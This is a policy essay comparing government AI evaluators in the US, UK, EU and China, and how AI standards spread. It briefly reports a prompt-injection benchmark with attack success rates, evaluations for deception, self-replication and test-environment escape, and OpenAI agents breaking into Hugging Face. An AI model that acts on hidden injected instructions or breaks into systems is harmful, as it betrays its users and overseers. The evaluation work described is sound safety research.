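CAISI has too few experts, but Transformer describes the ones it has as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. They include Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment. UK AISI's leaders have similar experience. It reports that its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

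A government needs enough evaluators because they constantly have to replace their tests. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was its hardest cyberattack test. The first time AISI used it, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in just over five hours without human help, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. AISI already needs a harder test, although the result does not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company, because the simulated network had no human defenders.

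Two published comparisons of the institutes' budgets look inconsistent. In July 2026 Transformer put CAISSI's funding for the year at about $15 million and that of Britain's AISI at almost six times as much. In November the Associated Press put CAISSI's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

The two ratios differ mainly because of a loan. Congress gave CAISI $10 million, and the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for computer projects across the federal government, lent it another $10 million over two years. Transformer counted half of the loan, for a total of $15 million, while the AP apparently left it out. They also seem to have used British budgets for different years. AISI's parent science department, DSIT (2025), planned £66 million for it in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30. At $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is 5.9 times $15 million,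 and £60 million is 8 times $10 million, so both ratios are correct for the budgets they compare. The AP's ratio is the better long-term guide because the loan will run out.

Neither budget is due to grow much. DSIT says AISI's funding is enough to maintain current operations. If prices rose by 2% a year, £60 million would buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27. A bill that the House science committee considered in June 2026 would raise CAISSI's funding to $20 million, the most that congressional spending limits allowed. The Great American AI Act, the discussion draft that would have licensed private verifiers, would have authorised $100 million, more than Britain spends.

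Running models can use up a small budget quickly. The model access METR used in its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, for example, was worth about 4% of CAISSI's yearly allocation.

An evaluator's own computers matter more for open-weight models, which anyone can download, than for closed models, which run on the developer's or a cloud company's machines. In 2025 CAISSI, then called CAISI, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek on servers CAISSI controlled, without needing the company's permission. AISI has priority access to British public facilities worth more than £1.5 billion, although it shares them with other researchers.

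### Access and secrets

For unreleased closed models, both institutes depend on what developers agree to show them. Transformer found that the documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI discovered and none that CAISSI discovered. This suggests AISI's work was more useful to the companies, but the evidence is indirect because developers may leave out findings that American officials want kept secret.

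Evaluators need secret knowledge to mark some tests. To judge whether a model's advice would help someone build a nuclear weapon, they have to know which steps are difficult and what the correct answers are. The American government probably knows more about this than any other government, but most of that knowledge is outside CAISI. The centre's 2025 mandate was to lead unclassified evaluations and work closely with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

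Comparing the two institutes may therefore understate what the American government as a whole can do. Outsiders cannot tell by how much, because the government does not publish the security agencies' tests.

AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ. AISI's interim director from September 2025 had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. AISI has since changed leaders again, so leadership turnover does not by itself explain CAISI's difficult year.

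### How AISI reaches ministers

On 30 November 2026 AISI published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which its directors briefed Burnham on the growing risks of AI. He had asked them to make it public. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027 (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). AISI is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami.

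Besides the letter, a recent attack by hackers on the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, contributed to this burst of activity. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* reports journalist Tom Ough's view that it took both to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. Politicians may often not act on evaluators' findings until there is an incident, but evaluators can have the evidence ready by then.

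AISI still has no power over developers. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report of 18 November, notes that AISI is not a regulator and warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

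The committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training and prohibit releases, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the rules. Keeping AISI out of enforcement might help it stay on good terms with developers, but they might still become more guarded if its findings could lead to a ban. The regulator would therefore also need legal powers of access.

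### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI had two directors and an acting head in 2026. In April the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. Transformer attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over and resigned after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on 21 July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would be acting head. Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

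The centre also lost control over what it could publish. White House officials told it to take down its May announcement of testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing assessments of models while the government carried out that month's executive order. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, reports both instructions, citing unnamed people who also said the centre was still testing models internally.

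The AP found in November that the centre had still not resumed publication. Implementing the order was a plausible reason for a short pause, but officials had finished the framework for early access by the beginning of August. Members of Congress had been asking since that month why publication had stopped.

NIST kept publishing documents on methods throughout, including its November draft on measuring uplift. The government was telling others how to test models without publishing its own results. That makes the methods harder to improve, because outside researchers often find flaws in a method by examining its results. The government can usually publish an assessment without the details that would help an attacker.

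Officials disagreed about who should test models. According to the Wall Street Journal, some were upset because they thought the June order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Others wanted the security agencies to have more say. OpenAI sided with the centre and called for it to get more resources and responsibilities. The article also reports that analysts think security officials might slow down releases, which gives developers a practical reason to prefer a civilian tester they know.

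By November the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices, two former officials told the AP anonymously. Critics feared that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

AISI is close to its head of government too. In mid-2026 its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's AI adviser. This helps findings reach decision-makers, but also gives politicians more opportunity to interfere. Publishing results, which AISI does and CAISSI currently does not, is a safeguard because a minister who ignores or misrepresents them can expect questions from Parliament and the press.

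### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

CAISSI's tests seem to have had little influence on one of the American government's most forceful decisions about AI. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable. Officials were especially worried about Mythos because it can carry out cyberattacks. The controls led Anthropic to take a model offline.

Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on the model's capabilities and that the centre seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline. But the outcome depended mostly on a struggle between people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic afterwards, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the Commerce Department to work with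 the company on restoring access. The centre also played little part when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

This account depends on reporting about private discussions, so it could underestimate the evaluators' influence. Perhaps everyone involved accepted that Mythos was good at cyberattacks and disagreed only about what to do, which a better test could not have settled.

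A standard could have helped if officials had agreed in advance which test result would lead to which restriction, and what a developer would have to fix to get the restriction lifted. The advisers could still have overruled it, but they would have had to explain why. The episode also shows that a government with legal authority can restrict a model even if it ignores its evaluators. Without them, it risks blocking a harmless model or letting a dangerous one through.

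### The EU AI Office

The European Union has given its AI Office much stronger powers than either institute has, but the office started with few technical experts. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff in total, including lawyers, economists and policy officers. Many of them work on matters other than frontier models, such as support for European AI companies.

The office therefore buys some of its expertise from outside. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, roughly an eighth of what Britain plans to spend on AISI in a year. Most of the work concerned particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and wider risks to society. Another contract was for software to test AI agents.

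Contractors can start work sooner than a government can recruit its own evaluators. But the office hiring them has to know enough to write a good contract and recognize a poor evaluation. The firms with the right skills may also work for the developers. An official who cannot repeat any part of a contractor's test will find it hard to defend the result against the developer's experts.

The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, with up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. The panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then evaluate the model under Article 92. It may also do so if a developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer complies with the act.

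The act does not require the office to test every frontier model before release. For most models, the office will start with the developer's own report, so its staff need to be good at spotting what is missing. By early December, the office had held its enforcement powers for only about four months, which is too short a time to judge whether its staff are good at this.

### China's evaluation bodies

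China spreads its evaluation work over several bodies. The one that most resembles other countries' safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in Paris in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. So far it has mainly represented China in international discussions. It does not belong to the International Network through which AISI and CAISI develop common methods.

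The member institutions do the testing. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. It used two thresholds, a yellow line for early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks.

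These tests cover much more dangerous abilities than the chatbot standard does, and the laboratory named the models it tested. But the laboratory also develops its own models, so it is partly assessing its competitors. The results are old for this field, since every model in the study dates from mid-2025 or earlier.

The academy is a research institute under China's industry ministry and runs safety benchmarks for Chinese companies. A different body, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has legal power over public chatbots. China has skilled evaluators and a regulator with strong powers, but little is publicly known about whether the regulator sees results like the Shanghai laboratory's or would reject a model because of them.

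### Do standards need a government that can evaluate?

The case for government evaluators can be set out as an argument:

1. A safety standard changes what developers do only if someone can find out whether their models meet it.
2. For dangerous capabilities, finding out takes skilled testing of the model itself.
3. Developers, and the firms they pay, have reasons to report favourable results.
4. Only a government has both independence from developers and the secret knowledge that some of the tests require.
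5. So a standard on dangerous capabilities changes what developers do only if some government can evaluate models itself.

The four cases give this argument a rough test.

| Case | Evaluation capability | Legal authority over frontier models | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Skilled but small at CAISSI, with secret capacity elsewhere | None for CAISSI, though the Commerce Department can impose export controls | Officials restricted two models, apparently with little regard to CAISSI's tests |
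| United Kingdom | Strong | None specific to frontier models | Developers reported AISI's findings, and the prime minister took up its warning |
| European Union | Limited, with help from contractors | Strong since August 2026 | Too early to tell |
| China | Skilled but scattered | Strong for services offered to the public | Companies follow a content standard in order to register |

China's content standard works without government tests of dangerous capabilities, because companies can assess their own chatbots against it. The argument for government testing concerns dangerous capabilities, so its conclusion does not extend to every AI standard. A government can enforce many useful requirements without advanced evaluators, including rules on incident reports, staff training and labelling AI-generated images.

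The British case supports the claim that skilled testing finds problems developers have missed. It also shows that evaluators can have some effect without legal powers. It doesn't establish whether AISI could get a company to give up a profitable release, and the Commons committee doubts that it could.

The American case shows that the argument is missing a step. Even if a government can evaluate models, its findings have to reach someone able and willing to act on them. Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the leading companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. A country could therefore satisfy every premise of the argument without changing what developers do.

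Premise 4 is the weakest. A private laboratory with security-cleared staff, funded by a levy on developers, could be independent and have access to secrets, so a government might only need to supervise it. Many important tests involve no secrets, such as tests for cheating or attempts to escape a test environment. The argument also requires only that "some government" evaluate models, so it gives every country a reason to want a capable evaluator somewhere but does not show that each country needs its own.

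The four cases can show how evaluation and legal authority work separately, but not how much more a government would achieve with both. The countries differ in their companies, politics and courts as well as in their evaluators. None clearly combines strong public evaluation of frontier models with strong legal authority over them, and none has yet enforced an agreed threshold for a dangerous capability.

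### Can private testers or borrowed results replace government ones?

A government could avoid the expense of testing models itself if private organisations tested them well enough. Logan Koepke, of the technology nonprofit Upturn, told the AP that the purpose of government testing becomes unclear when the largest companies are also encouraged to evaluate themselves or hire outside evaluators.

Private testers can produce useful public information. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker launched by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as agents. In one test, attackers hid malicious instructions in material that the model was processing. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia. A company choosing a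 model could use that comparison without waiting for a government or a standard.

Gray Swan says that it pays for its public evaluations and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which could raise concerns about favouritism, although Nvidia's model came last in that test. A more serious limitation is that the tracker helps buyers choose between models, whereas a government deciding whether to allow a release needs tests beforehand, sometimes with the safeguards off. The AP notes that developers can limit private evaluators' access or stop using them. They can do the same to AISI and CAISI, but offending a government is riskier for a company than dropping a contractor. A law guaranteeing access for licensed private testers would remove much of this difference.

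Private testers also lack an agreed method for testing agents. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gives the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the booking was right, so they could miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. If private firms examine an agent's steps in different ways, a government will need its own experts to decide whose result to believe. The Commons committee argues that AI safety cannot be managed unless the government can assemble the right skills.

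The other way to save money is to use a foreign institute's results. Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and a shared result costs the second country almost nothing. Sharing works best when both countries use the same version of a model in the same languages and worry about the same dangers.

A country that uses another country's evaluations also depends on that country staying willing and able to share them. AISI and CAISSI have a memorandum on sharing research and testing models together, so a close partner may still receive results privately. But a country that relied on CAISSI's public assessments would have had nothing new from June 2026 until at least November, a period in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

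## Whether leading in AI lets a country set the standards

Britain has gained some influence over American developers through skilled evaluators. The US government expects influence over standards to come mainly from industrial strength. "Whoever builds the largest SI ecosystem will set the global standards," according to *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the White House home page for federal policy on the technology. The wording is almost unchanged from the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), which also promised the winner economic and military benefits.

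Writing a safety standard, getting it adopted abroad and making AI safer are separate achievements, and leading in AI may help a country with one and not the others. If leading lets a country set the standards, a country that wants safe AI should build leading companies first and write standards later, and a country that can't build them will have to accept standards set elsewhere.

### What the American export programme exports

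In its summary of the 2025 plan, the White House says the United States must drive the adoption of American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world, and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The think tank CNAS (2025) describes this as a change of strategy. The Trump administration promotes exports, whereas the Biden administration relied mainly on restricting exports of advanced chips, and its January 2025 rules on worldwide access to computing power angered allies.

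Its main instrument is a Commerce Department programme that helps groups of companies sell complete packages of American AI abroad. According to the International Trade Administration, its head, Under Secretary William Kimmitt, wants the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". The White House's original definition of a package included standards, as MeriTalk reported in July 2025.

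The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires proposals to cover five layers: hardware, data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications. Applicants must explain which American cybersecurity standards their security measures would meet, but may use comparable frameworks that suit the target market. The selection criteria do not mention any standard for testing dangerous capabilities.

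Most of the conditions concern nationality. The department presumes that a package has enough American content if at least 51% of the value of its hardware is American. It will not accept open-weight models from Chinese developers. This second condition rules out DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, according to an analysis by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin that Infobae's *Estados Unidos nombrará “campeones nacionales” de la IA a Nvidia, OpenAI* (2026) summarises. The institute also warns that the choice of packages is largely at the department's discretion.

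The department received 78 applications (the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026)). In November it selected 33 consortia, led by 19 companies (the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*). The consortia get help with marketing, but no contracts. On 30 November the department opened a second route for groups pursuing a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. A foreign government could therefore buy American chips through the programme without adopting any American practice for testing models.

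### What spreads with a product

The official documents do not explain how a large industry would let a country set global standards. It could happen in four ways. Exported products may spread their makers' practices. Leading firms may fill the committees that write standards. Those firms may be the only ones able to show that a demanding requirement is feasible. Other countries may copy the leading country.

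Some standards spread well through products. In November 2024 the American developer Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a shared way to connect AI models to other software. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following spring because a model is more useful when it works with everyone's tools, so no government had to promote it.

Safety practices are harder to spread this way. Suppose a leading developer adopts a practice and its rival has to decide whether to follow. The table shows invented scores for how each company fares, where 4 is best.

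| The rival's choice | Common connector | Two months of safety tests before release |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the leader | Leader 4, rival 3 | Leader 3, rival 3 |
| Goes its own way | Leader 1, rival 1 | Leader 1, rival 4 |

The rival adopts the leader's connector because it gets 3 by following and only 1 by refusing, even though it might have preferred its own design. With safety tests, the rival gets 3 by following and 4 by releasing its product while the leader is still testing, so it has no reason to follow the leader's example unless something changes the scores, such as a law, a demanding customer or the fear of a scandal.

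A buyer also gets only some of the developer's safety practices. A Brazilian bank that pays for access to an American model gets the refusals the developer trained into it, but no assurance about how the developer will test the next model. If the bank instead downloads an open-weight model, it can even remove the refusals by retraining the model.

China's experience gives the claim some support, because Chinese developers borrowed test methods from the leaders in AI, but the borrowing did not last once they had strong products of their own. Yang Lei, of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, told a meeting in December 2025 that Chinese developers used to rely on foreign chips, models and test methods. He expects China to supply all of these itself as its industry matures, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025).

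A leading country could also make safety a condition of sale. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting countries import the most advanced chips only if an international agency has certified their rules for frontier AI. He argues that suppliers are few enough for this to work. Many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods that governments control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

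This is probably the most direct way to turn an industrial lead into a safety standard, and the American programme does not use it. But the agency would need agreed tests before it could certify anyone, and the anger over the Biden rules shows how allies may react to conditions. Buyers may also have alternatives, and more demanding American conditions would make suppliers without them more attractive. Huawei and other Chinese companies have expanded in Europe and Latin America, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen*.

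### Who wins in the committees

American companies had a large industry behind them long before AI, so their record in standards committees helps test whether a large industry is enough to control those committees. The political scientists Walter Mattli and Tim Büthe studied that record in *Setting International Standards* (2003). They start from situations like the connector, in which everyone gains from a common standard but each side prefers its own. They argue that the advantage often goes to firms whose national system for writing standards fits well with the international one. The fit is largely accidental, because countries designed their systems long before international standards mattered so much.

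ISO and IEC give each member country one vote on the final text. The committee has settled most of the content by then, so to influence a standard, a firm has to learn of the project early and help write the drafts. Objections also carry more weight when a country presents a single position.

European countries usually have a single national standards body, which passes information to companies and combines their views into one position. American companies deal with several hundred competing organisations, including some 300 trade associations. These organisations earn money by selling standards and tend to share information only with their members.

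In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) tested the idea with a survey from 2001 and 2002. They received 1,385 responses from standards experts at companies in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom, in five industries including chemicals, steel and medical devices. Large majorities in both Europe and the United States expected more standards to become international. But 93% of the Europeans thought standards should be international first and foremost, compared with 52% of the Americans.

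The survey also found that early drafts of international standards differed from American practice more often than from European practice, a statistically significant gap. This suggests that the standards do not simply codify what companies in the largest market, the United States, already do. Companies that changed a draft mostly credited their early involvement.

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a big market automatically gives a country control of the committees, but they don't show that economic strength is unimportant. The United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so the survey mostly shows what matters between equals. Büthe and Mattli expect rich countries to have much more influence than poor ones, because experts and travel cost money. A later dissertation, *The Politics of International Standardization*, finds that political, economic and strategic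 factors all drive ISO's work.

Americans tend to prevail in setting financial standards. *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their book in The Regulatory Review, attributes this to well-organised American institutions for accounting standards. The country's overall economic power cannot explain why it prevails in finance but loses in another field.

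China seems to have learned how to organise its work on AI standards. Its national committee mirrors SC 42, the international AI committee, and has registered more than 100 experts there. SESEC reports that these experts have led the work on six published documents and are leading five more. One of the six is ISO/IEC TS 4213, the method for testing classifiers. Two others are technical reports, which describe a subject without setting requirements, so the total is a poor measure of how much Chinese experts have shaped what companies must do.

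Leading an international project does not oblige a country to use the result. China leads SC 42's work on guidance for the risks of generative AI. Contributors from Alibaba Cloud used the framework from that guidance to draft a Chinese national standard, but they expect to change the technical content so much that the standard will not count as an adoption of the international text. Many of the Chinese experts wanted to publish the national standard before the international one.

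### Anthropic's race to the top

The safety version of the argument is about companies as much as countries. Anthropic has long argued that it needs to build frontier models partly so that others will take its safety practices seriously. A company that sells a leading model while taking a precaution shows that the precaution is commercially viable, which a think tank can't do by recommending it. Competitors then face pressure from customers, employees and governments to do the same, a process Anthropic calls a "race to the top".

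The spread of safety frameworks is the best evidence that leading in AI lets a country set the standards. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, which called for stricter safeguards as its models became more capable. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would write one. In 2025, such frameworks became part of the rules in the EU's Code of Practice and California's law SB 53.

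Anthropic's position at the frontier probably made the idea more credible, but others also contributed. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a nonprofit that later became METR and had no models of its own, with helping to develop the policy. OpenAI was already working on similar questions, and governments supplied a good deal of the pressure on the companies in Seoul.

Companies also adopted mainly the form, since each still chooses its own danger levels. A leader that shows a precaution is feasible makes it harder for others to refuse, but regulators may come to treat the leader's practice as the most they can require. The EU is exposed to this risk because its law requires evaluations that reflect the "state of the art", which American companies largely determine.

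Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a national version of the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from adversaries, and then offer the benefits to countries that supported its strategy.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, called for outside evaluators embedded in the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. The race to the top predicts this kind of matching, though so far it is only a promise. A company can admit evaluators on its own with only a modest disadvantage, but if it slows down alone, it gets the leader's score of 1 in the table.

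### Bradford's Brussels effect

A government can also influence foreign companies by controlling access to customers. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, calls the European form of this the Brussels effect. She uses the term for the EU's ability to change products worldwide without asking other countries to agree. In her account, five conditions make it possible:

- The market is too large for companies to give up.
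- The regulator has the expertise and powers to enforce its rules.
- It prefers stricter rules than other governments do.
- The rules protect something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers.
- It costs companies less to follow one strict rule everywhere than to make different versions.

None of the five requires domestic producers that lead the industry. The EU also does not need to write better technical standards than anyone else, as long as companies want its customers enough to follow its existing standards.

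Frontier AI meets some of the conditions better than others. The EU has hundreds of millions of consumers who are not moving elsewhere, but its AI Office has few technical experts. Whether the last condition is met depends on the duty. When a developer tests a model for the European market, buyers of the same model in Brazil also benefit. But a developer can just as easily delay a product only in Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU new versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation, and released them elsewhere.

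Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), two years before the EU adopted the AI Act. They examined whether companies would change the products they sell outside Europe and whether foreign governments would copy the rules. They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the act, with product changes most likely at large American companies whose systems the act treats as high-risk.

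It is too early to confirm that prediction, because the EU has postponed the main high-risk duties. Until they apply, a foreign company has little legal reason to follow EN 18286. The rules for frontier models have had more effect. The EU has few leading developers of its own, but most of the leading American ones signed its Code of Practice. Several of them had safety frameworks before the code existed, however, so their signatures are weak evidence that the EU changed what they do outside the EU.

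The code combines both kinds of influence. American companies supplied much of the practice, and the EU used its market and its law to make that practice harder to abandon. Neither could easily have done the other's part, because the EU had no frontier AI company whose practice it could cite, and the companies could not bind their competitors.

### Does racing weaken the will to set standards?

The effort to lead may make a government less willing to adopt standards. "Removing Red Tape and Onerous Regulation" is the first item on the White House's list of ways to speed up innovation. The 2025 AI Action Plan also proposed keeping federal AI funding from states with burdensome AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *President Trump’s AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*. Foreign governments can copy American guidance and American companies' practices, but the United States has no binding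 federal standard for frontier models.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is a simple model of how a race to build AI could lead teams to neglect safety. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of caution *s* between 0 and 1. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. The chance that the winner's AI causes no disaster is its *s*. In the model, danger increases when the teams have more to lose from a rival's victory. It also increases when they know more about one another's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to be less cautious.

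The model also supports the best reply from those who want to lead. A team that is 0.3 ahead of a reckless rival can choose a caution level of almost 0.3 and still win, while a team only 0.05 ahead can choose almost no caution if it wants to win. By this reasoning, a country has time to be careful if it has a large lead, but not if it is level with its competitors.

A national lead does not automatically give companies that time. The United States may be well ahead of China while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are close to one another, and a company that pauses loses customers to its American competitors first. The government could use the national lead to improve safety by requiring all of them to take the same precautions, but many supporters of the race say that kind of binding rule would endanger the lead.

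Governments that fear falling behind in AI can be as reluctant to burden their companies as governments that want to stay ahead. The EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems as part of a package to simplify its digital rules, which the European Commission defended as good for competitiveness. Unfinished standards were another reason for the delay.

Racing makes standards politically harder to adopt, but it hasn't made them impossible. California, where several of the leading developers are based, passed SB 53, and members of both parties have proposed federal bills. The Commerce Department also restricted two American models in 2026, though it had no agreed standard to guide it.

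### Writing, adoption and safety

The American, European and Chinese records look different depending on which achievement one counts.

| | What it has written | Adoption abroad | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developers | Safety frameworks and a common connector for agents | The EU code relies on similar frameworks | Some repairs after outside tests, but each company sets its own limits |
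| US government | NIST guidance, but no binding federal standard for frontier models | The International Network's first guidance builds on a NIST draft | Better measurement, with no limits on models |
| European Union | EN 18286 and the Code of Practice | Most leading American developers signed the code | Too early to tell |
| China | Drafts among 344 planned AI standards, and six international documents led | Mainly through ISO and IEC | Pass marks for chatbot content, not for dangerous capabilities |

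The United States has the strongest industry of the three, but sales contributed little to its government's clearest success abroad, the use of NIST's draft on automated benchmarks by other members of the International Network. NIST had done careful work on a subject that they also needed to cover, and they could use the draft without buying American models. The industry's lead may have helped indirectly, since it gives American evaluators early access to many of the most capable models.

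China has strong developers and plans far more AI standards than the other two have for frontier models, but its domestic rules have limited reach. People around the world download Chinese open-weight models, yet a developer in Indonesia who builds a chatbot on Qwen does not have to meet China's 90% pass mark.

Adoption abroad also doesn't guarantee that a standard improves safety. A Canadian company that sells recruitment software in Europe might adopt EN 18286 for all its products, which would improve its records and perhaps its treatment of job applicants. But even if every country adopted the standard, the risk of a frontier model helping someone make a weapon would not change.

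Users in other countries benefited from the repairs that OpenAI and Anthropic made after the American and British tests of 2025. Neither government had set a standard for the companies to meet, and Britain had not sold those users a leading model.

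## How countries without leading developers adopt standards

Most countries have no leading AI developer, but many have already adopted AI standards. Fewer can test whether an AI system meets one. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, uses public documents up to 31 August 2026 to compare 24 countries. Its 22 indicators cover areas from laws and institutions to international cooperation. It found relatively stable arrangements for setting and updating standards in 16 countries. Fewer than 40%, or at most nine countries, had such arrangements for safety audits and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Only six had them for reporting incidents. At least seven countries therefore had relatively stable arrangements for standards but not for testing.

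### What the scores measure

The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They used the answers to place the country in one of five tiers for each indicator, from S (highest) to D, and counted S and A as relatively stable. A country gets an A for standards if it has a national AI standard, is a full member of the international AI committee SC 42, and has one more arrangement, such as a public plan for future standards. An identical copy of an international standard counts as a national one, so a country can get an A even if no one there has tested a model.

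An A for red teaming and audits has stricter criteria, which may explain some of the gap between the two figures. Institutions in the country must have published evaluation results for a complete system or an agent, along with either red-team results or official rules and guidance on assessment.

The scores mostly record whether an arrangement exists, not whether it works. A few tiers require evidence of action. For example, a country gets an A for incident reporting only if officials have published records of specific incidents they dealt with. But the criteria don't cover how well officials handled those incidents.

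The researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a government that publishes little may look worse than it is. The sample includes the United States, China and the United Kingdom, so the shares for countries without leading developers are probably lower. Only three countries in the sample, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are in the poorer half of the World Bank's income scale.

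Chinese researchers wrote the text, and China is one of the countries they assessed. A researcher at the University of Cambridge co-led the programme, and the contributors included the British Standards Institution, Alibaba and Tencent. The detailed criteria are public, so anyone who suspects bias can apply them to the same countries.

### Copying an international standard

The easiest way for a country to adopt a standard is to copy an international one. Its national standards body can take ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, give it a national number and translate it if necessary. Local companies then follow the same requirements as their foreign customers, and the country doesn't need to find dozens of specialists to write its own standard.

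Trade law encourages countries to copy international standards. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their technical regulations, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, such as safety. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the international standard and pursues one of the aims named in the agreement is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade. This presumption protects a small country that fears a complaint from a larger trading partner.

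The article can also help a small country challenge a larger one. The EU had reserved the name "sardines" for a European species, although an international food standard let Peru sell its own species as sardines with a qualifying word. Peru complained to the WTO and won in 2002.

Article 2.4 is much less useful for frontier AI, because the agreement excludes services and there is no international standard on dangerous capabilities to copy. Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science probably does not count as one, because the agreement defines an international body as one open to at least all WTO members, and the network has ten members. A government that wanted to make a test for cyberattack capabilities mandatory could use the network's methods or NIST's, but it would not get the legal protection of an ISO standard.

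Copying a standard can also leave a country with the harder work of developing tests and training staff to run them. On 27 October 2026 Eswatini's standards authority and a company called AICE Africa launched an AI safety and standards centre, which will draw on ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*, the test laboratory is still a proposal, and certification will depend on validated methods, qualified staff and accreditation. Eswatini could copy both standards quickly, but neither contains a test that its laboratory could run on a model.

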